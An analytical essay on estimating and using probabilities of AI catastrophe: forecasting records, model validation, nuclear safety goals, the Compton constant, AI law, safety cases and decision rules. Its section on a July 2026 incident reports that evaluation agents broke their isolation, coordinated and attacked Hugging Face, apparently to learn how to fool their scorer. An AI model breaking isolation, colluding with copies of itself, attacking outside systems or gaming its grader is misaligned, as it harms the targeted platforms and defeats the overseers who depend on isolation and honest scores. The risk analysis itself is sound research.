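Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can give probabilities to events that happen only once. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* had already defended the practice. He points out that "unlikely" could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of landing on Mars by 2050, and that a space agency would plan differently for each. A percentage also doesn't imply much knowledge. The chance of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction.

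Alexander also cites Samotsvety, a forecasting team. Events it gives a 17% probability happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader who relies on its numbers will do better than one who guesses. This is a good reason to use its forecasts of impeachments and elections, but not its forecasts of extinction, because nobody can compare those with results. Alexander agrees that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about politics, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a tentative opinion.

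Another reply is that an unreliable estimate may be too low. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of such a radical technology, and that society should go ahead with it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answered with the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There are no past visits to count and no theory of alien behavior, but this is no reason to think the ship is harmless.

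Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, so they discuss only the reasons estimates might be too high and do not make Cowen's argument. For example, people who find AI frightening may be more likely to join the AI safety community or take up forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Someone can know that a measure raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with driving without a seat belt, but they still need evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor leave their evidence for a later essay.

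A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. It argues, among other things, that numerical forecasts create accountability because anyone can track who predicts AI progress accurately. The 2022 forecasting tournament has since tested this argument.

### The tournament's record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems later achieved.

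| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in AI would raise all four scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. For the olympiad result alone, the ratio is less than four.

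The experts had no such advantage on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. They are a poor guide to extinction, because a formula that predicts no change would be right every year until the year an extinction happened.

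The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy so far would therefore do little to settle the disagreement about extinction. That may change when the next group of questions has answers in 2030, because the current 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill.

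Doubts about AI progress only partly explained the superforecasters' low extinction estimate, so the AI results also do not show that the estimate was too low by a similar factor.

### Testing the parts of a model

Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records. No such record exists for AI catastrophe, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem with 22 experts at a workshop. The participants did not agree on what should count as adequate validation, but they suggested ways to test parts of a model.

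One way to test an estimate is to run an experiment on a single step. In the invented hacking example, experts judged that a new AI system would raise criminals' chance of taking control of a network from 40% to 60%. Researchers could give the system to one group of novice hackers, withhold it from another, and set both groups the same task. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 19 percentage points, almost as large as the predicted effect. With 200 in each group, it would be about 10 points. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model, because otherwise the two would match automatically.

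Such trials may soon be the only way to measure how much AI helps attackers. As criminals and companies use AI for more of their work, analysts will have fewer attacks that don't involve AI to compare against.

Forecasts of early indicators are another partial test, and Narayanan and Kapoor support them if the outcome is clear and meaningful. Their example of one that fails this condition is a Metaculus question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, because its answer depended on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the combined forecast of 96% but think it means little for policy.

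An indicator must also be more likely under one model than another. Suppose an assessor gives equal weight to a model in which the chance of losing control of AI is 30% and a model in which it is 2%, for an average of 16%. Some indicator has a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 under the first model and a 50% chance under the second. If it appears, the average rises only to about 17%.

Analysts can also test whether a model's conclusions are stable. Jackson and colleagues mention Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total effect among several causes. Suppose a threat has a 20% chance of arising and its barrier has a 50% chance of failing, so the risk is 10%. Better training cuts the chance of the threat to 10%, and better monitoring cuts the barrier's chance of failing to 10%. Together they lower the risk to 1%, a reduction of 9 percentage points. Training accounts for 5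 of those points if it is counted first but only 1 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Monitoring accounts for 8 points if it is counted first and 4 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is 6.

If monitoring still ranks above training when other experts supply the numbers, the ranking does not depend on whose numbers the analyst used. The model could still be wrong, because a bowtie that omits the most dangerous threat may give the same ranking with every expert's numbers.

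Comparing a model of AI catastrophe with models that have different structures may reveal something it omits. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but assessors of AI catastrophe cannot, because they have no outcomes to score predictions against. They can still look for the assumption that makes two models disagree and try to test it.

A written record of assumptions, like the one in the PRA for AI framework, shows analysts what to revise when something changes. The workshop's participants generally thought that analysts should revise an estimate when new evidence appears, as well as on a regular schedule. That evidence could be a much more capable model or an incident that contradicts an assumption.

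### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such an incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

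The incident is direct evidence about some inputs. Any risk model that assumes isolation between agents is close to perfect, or that copies of an AI will not cooperate against their instructions, needs correcting. For example, suppose an analyst had estimated a 10% chance that isolation fails in a large evaluation, and gave that estimate the same weight as a record of one failure in ten evaluations. The incident would raise the estimate to 2 in 11, or 18%.

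Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and they were reading the same messages. For estimating how AI systems in general would behave, the attack is therefore closer to one observation than to 533.

How much the incident changes an estimate of the risk of losing control depends on whether it would have been less likely if the overall risk were low. An assessor who divides belief equally between a 30% risk and a 2% risk has a combined estimate of 16%. If the incident was three times as likely in the more dangerous case, the estimate rises to 23%. If impossible tasks and large budgets would have led to the same attack in either case, it stays at 16%. Counting agents or messages cannot determine which assumption is right.

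One of the investigators, Cotra (2026), changed her mind a great deal. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that she had expected a few separate escapes, not a large organized effort. Compared with the cheating by AI systems that was publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is her judgment of how close the attack came to a takeover, which has no agreed scale, and is not a probability. One commenter had not been surprised at all, and another thought the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

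The evidence also has an unusual weakness. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

A nuclear analyst scoring a precursor would next ask how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation group METR wants independent investigators to examine both the origin of the behavior and the potential for worse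 after incidents like this one, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take months. Until someone answers all three questions, an assessor can use the incident to revise the estimated chance that agents escape and cooperate, but has to guess how close the incident came to a loss of control.

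## Using the estimates in decisions

People use estimates of AI risk to rank safeguards, choose research topics, enforce limits on acceptable risk and justify costly policies. An estimate can be too uncertain or inaccurate for one of these uses but good enough for another.

### Which errors matter

In a hypothetical assessment, three pathways to losing control of AI have probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%, and no two can happen together. Better monitoring would halve the first probability, and tighter access controls would halve the second at the same cost. The government has set a limit of 2% on the total probability. The table shows what changes if the assessor's figures are too high.

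| | Figures correct | All three ten times too high | Only the first ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Reduction from monitoring | 2.5 points | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| Reduction from access controls | 1.5 points | 0.15 points | 1.5 points |
| Better purchase | Monitoring | Monitoring | Access controls |
| Within the 2% limit? | No | Yes | No |

If all the figures are ten times too high, monitoring is still the better purchase, but the risk no longer exceeds the limit. If only the first figure is wrong, the total is still over the limit, but monitoring is no longer the better purchase. Ranking safeguards therefore requires the relative sizes of the pathways to be about right, while enforcing a limit requires an accurate total, unless the estimate is very far from the limit.

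Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious, upper-bound estimates to enforce a limit, but accept rougher or lower-bound estimates for setting priorities. Most models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they are better suited to comparing safeguards than to guaranteeing safety. The workshop's participants expected analysts to need separate models for enforcing limits and setting priorities.

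Research is valuable if its result could change a decision. Suppose a policy would halve the risk, and a government considers the policy's drawbacks as bad as 2 percentage points of risk. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the policy reduces it by 5 points on average, for a net gain of 3. A study that revealed the true risk would let the government skip the policy at 1% and adopt it at 19%, raising the average gain to 3.75 points. But if the risk were either 9% or 11%, the government would adopt the policy in both cases, and the study would be worthless. Ranges that reflect the full uncertainty are therefore more important for choosing research than an accurate central figure. A reader of the 2026 bowtie's range of 11.3% to 14.4% could wrongly conclude that little is left to learn.

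### Limits in other industries

In 1973, staff at the US nuclear regulator suggested that a serious reactor accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for numerical goals after Three Mile Island and drafted the first set in 1980. The committee acknowledged that engineers would often have to rely on judgment, but thought the goals would give them a yardstick.

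Each of the committee's rules on accidents and deaths set an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. Owners would also have to keep making improvements that cost less than about $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death. The committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. It doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with high confidence, so it added a separate limit on how often a melt could lead to a large release.

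The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its final safety goals in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of that person's risk from all other accidents. If the chance of dying in other accidents is 1 in 2,000 a year, reactor accidents should add no more than 1 in 2 million. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The goals were not a regulation, but they influenced how the NRC decided whether to require safety improvements at existing plants.

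*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that many regulators limit a person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year, and that most seem to have copied the figure from other industries or countries. Limits on large accidents vary far more, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

Many industries use two risk thresholds. Risks above the higher one are unacceptable. Between the two, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics call this vague and say it stifles innovation. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules while keeping its dose limits, according to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor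 licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026).

Extinction would kill everyone, so limiting each person's risk of death from AI to one in a million per year would require an extinction risk at least that low. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 per year, or 50 times the limit. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is nearly 400 times the limit. The members of the public who answered in odds put extinction from any cause at 1 in 15 million by 2100, which is well below the limit.

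Rules for large accidents give stranger results when extended to extinction. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 per year, and it becomes 100 times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 60 sextillion (6 followed by 22 zeros) per year. Nobody could show that any technology meets that limit.

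### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, and they would use it only to pick out models that need closer examination. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a probability of a given amount of harm. Society cares about the risk itself, but capabilities are much easier to test.

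Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how capabilities could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit without extra safeguards. The developer then tests for that level. Because the capability threshold is only as reliable as the model behind it, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not determine them.

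Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different assessors about each one. This would make it harder to steer the overall estimate, but assessors who see only their own step may be more prone to the multiple-stage fallacy, which would make the estimate too low.

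A regulator also has to decide what each limit covers. If society accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million from all advanced AI, and developers release 100 models a year, each model's equal share is 1 in 100 million. A regulator who applied the original limit to each model separately would allow 100 times the intended total.

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can excuse its own risk by pointing to the others. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each release adds 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk. Every company can call its latest model a small addition, but the 20 releases together add 2 percentage points a year.

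### The Compton constant

Engels, Baek, the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues have proposed that developers estimate the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines as the probability that humans lose control of superintelligent AI. They hope to estimate it by testing how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, but have so far used only simple games.

They also show how repeated risks add up. If each attempt to control a new system fails with probability p, and developers make an attempt every τ months, the chance of still being in control after t months is

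P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ).

With a 1% chance of failure each month, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 months, just under six years. Making attempts half as often would double that time. This calculation assumes that each attempt is equally risky and that one failure is permanent.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives Tegmark's estimate as 90%. He told companies it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He wants them to agree on a standard method for calculating the risk, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety.

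The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 article quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

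Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists compared the energy that burning air would release with the energy it would lose, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

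The figure has been repeated for decades without a calculation that anyone can check, and it has changed in retelling. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as 3 in 100,000. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is 90 times lower.

The bomb is also a poor model for the calculation Tegmark wants. Its designers had to rule out one physical reaction, and they could calculate that reaction's energy balance from known physics. No comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent AI would do. A company that calculated its Compton constant today would have to rely on judgments like those in the 2026 bowtie, though publishing them would at least let outsiders dispute them.

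### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of control. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for modeling and estimating these risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. A company may express its estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix, or a word such as "moderate", so the code does not require a numerical probability.

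California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summaries of their assessments. The law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, referring only to a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer can therefore comply without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and regulators have no maximum probability to compare an estimate with.

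Companies have not filled this gap themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to keep risk at an "acceptable" level without defining the term, and had no criteria for risks from AI with the wrong goals. The evaluation recommends that developers state the maximum risk they will accept for each type of danger, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm.

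### Safety cases

A developer can also defend a decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A PRA can supply some of that evidence, and the safety case can justify the PRA's inputs.

Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its control within a year. The PRA gives a 1% chance that the agent tries to escape, a 10% chance that monitoring misses the attempt and a 5% chance that the shutdown system then fails. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of escape, which supports the claim. The safety case has to include evidence for each figure, such as results from simulated attacks on the monitoring and unannounced shutdown drills.

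The argument also has to justify multiplying the failure probabilities, which assumes that monitoring and shutdown fail independently. If staff rely on the monitoring to know when to shut the agent down, the shutdown system might fail half the time when monitoring has missed the attempt. The risk is then 1 in 2,000, and the claim fails even though the drills went well. Reviewers can use the PRA to find the assumptions the whole argument depends on.

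An argument for safety can also rest on what a model cannot do. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

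The reason for a low risk affects how long it will stay low. Suppose one company's model has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and its safeguards would fail half the time. Another company's model has a 50% chance of being capable, but its safeguards would fail only 1% of the time. Both risks are 0.5%, assuming each model would try to cause a catastrophe. If each company then releases a model that is certainly capable, and the company's safeguards work as well as before, the first company's risk rises to 50% and the second's to 1%. A safety case that rests on limited capabilities therefore needs a new argument before the next large advance.

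### Costs and benefits

To justify a costly policy, a government also has to estimate how much the policy would reduce the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones noted that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a roughly 0.3% risk of death from COVID-19. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce the risk from AI could be justified, even without counting future generations.

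A rough calculation makes the case for reducing the risk look strong. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, based largely on how much money people accept to take on small risks or pay to reduce them. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year.

A program to reduce the risk of extinction from AI that spent 1% of US output each year for ten years would cost about $3 trillion. Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives $3,400 trillion, so the program would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk over the decade were 1%, the program would have to remove about a tenth of it. If the risk were 0.1%, it would have to remove nearly nine-tenths, and if the risk were 0.05%, even eliminating it would not be worth the cost. Nobody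 has measured how much risk such spending would remove. Some policies might increase the risk, for example by pushing development toward less careful companies.

Including future generations makes the benefits enormous but creates a different problem. Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, so a project that did this would rank above one certain to save 1,000 people today. But nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a trillion, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by the same amount. Jones's argument avoids this problem because it counts only people alive now and concerns risks of around one percent.

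One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but people can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below the cutoff. If 10,000 AI systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, a regulator who ignored risks that small would ignore a total risk of about 1%.

Critics also object that a calculation can make guesses look more reliable than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. An analyst can reduce this danger by publishing the break-even point instead of a single verdict. Readers can then see that the spending program is worth its cost only if it removes at least 0.09 percentage points of risk, and judge for themselves whether it would. This doesn't make the inputs more reliable, and officials may still quote only the conclusion.

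### Precaution and robustness

A precautionary approach is based on the severity of the possible harm and does not require a reliable probability. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. Most people would refuse the offer, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives.

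Cost-benefit analysis gives the same answer here. A 1% chance of killing four people costs $400,000 at $10 million a life, far more than five minutes are worth. Cost-benefit analysis and a precautionary rule differ when the benefits are also large, as when AI might cure major diseases. The precautionary rule could still forbid the gamble, especially if the people at risk had not agreed to it. But delay can also be catastrophic. If advanced AI might prevent a deadly pandemic, a rule against every action that could lead to disaster would forbid both building it and stopping its development.

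Robust methods are used to find a policy that does reasonably well under several assumptions. The table gives invented losses for three policies in two possible worlds, one where AI is fairly safe and one where it is very dangerous.

| Policy | Loss if AI is fairly safe | Loss if AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 100 |
| Licensing and safety tests | 8 | 28 |
| A ban on advanced AI | 24 | 24 |

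Someone who wants the smallest worst-case loss would choose the ban, because its loss never exceeds 24. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each policy with the best choice for each world and favors the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. That policy is licensing, which is never more than 8 points worse than the best choice, while a ban could be 24 points worse and having no new rules could be 76 points worse.

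Neither rule uses the probability of the dangerous world, so both give the same answer whether that probability is 50% or one in a billion. Adding a far-fetched scenario with a huge loss can change the result, and so can leaving out a real danger. The analyst therefore has to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

Decision-makers can use the same table with a rough probability. Having no new rules gives the lowest average loss if the probability of the dangerous world is below 10%, licensing does if it is between 10% and 80%, and a ban does if it is above 80%. Two advisers who put the probability at 20% and 70% could therefore agree on licensing, while two who put it at 9% and 11% would not.
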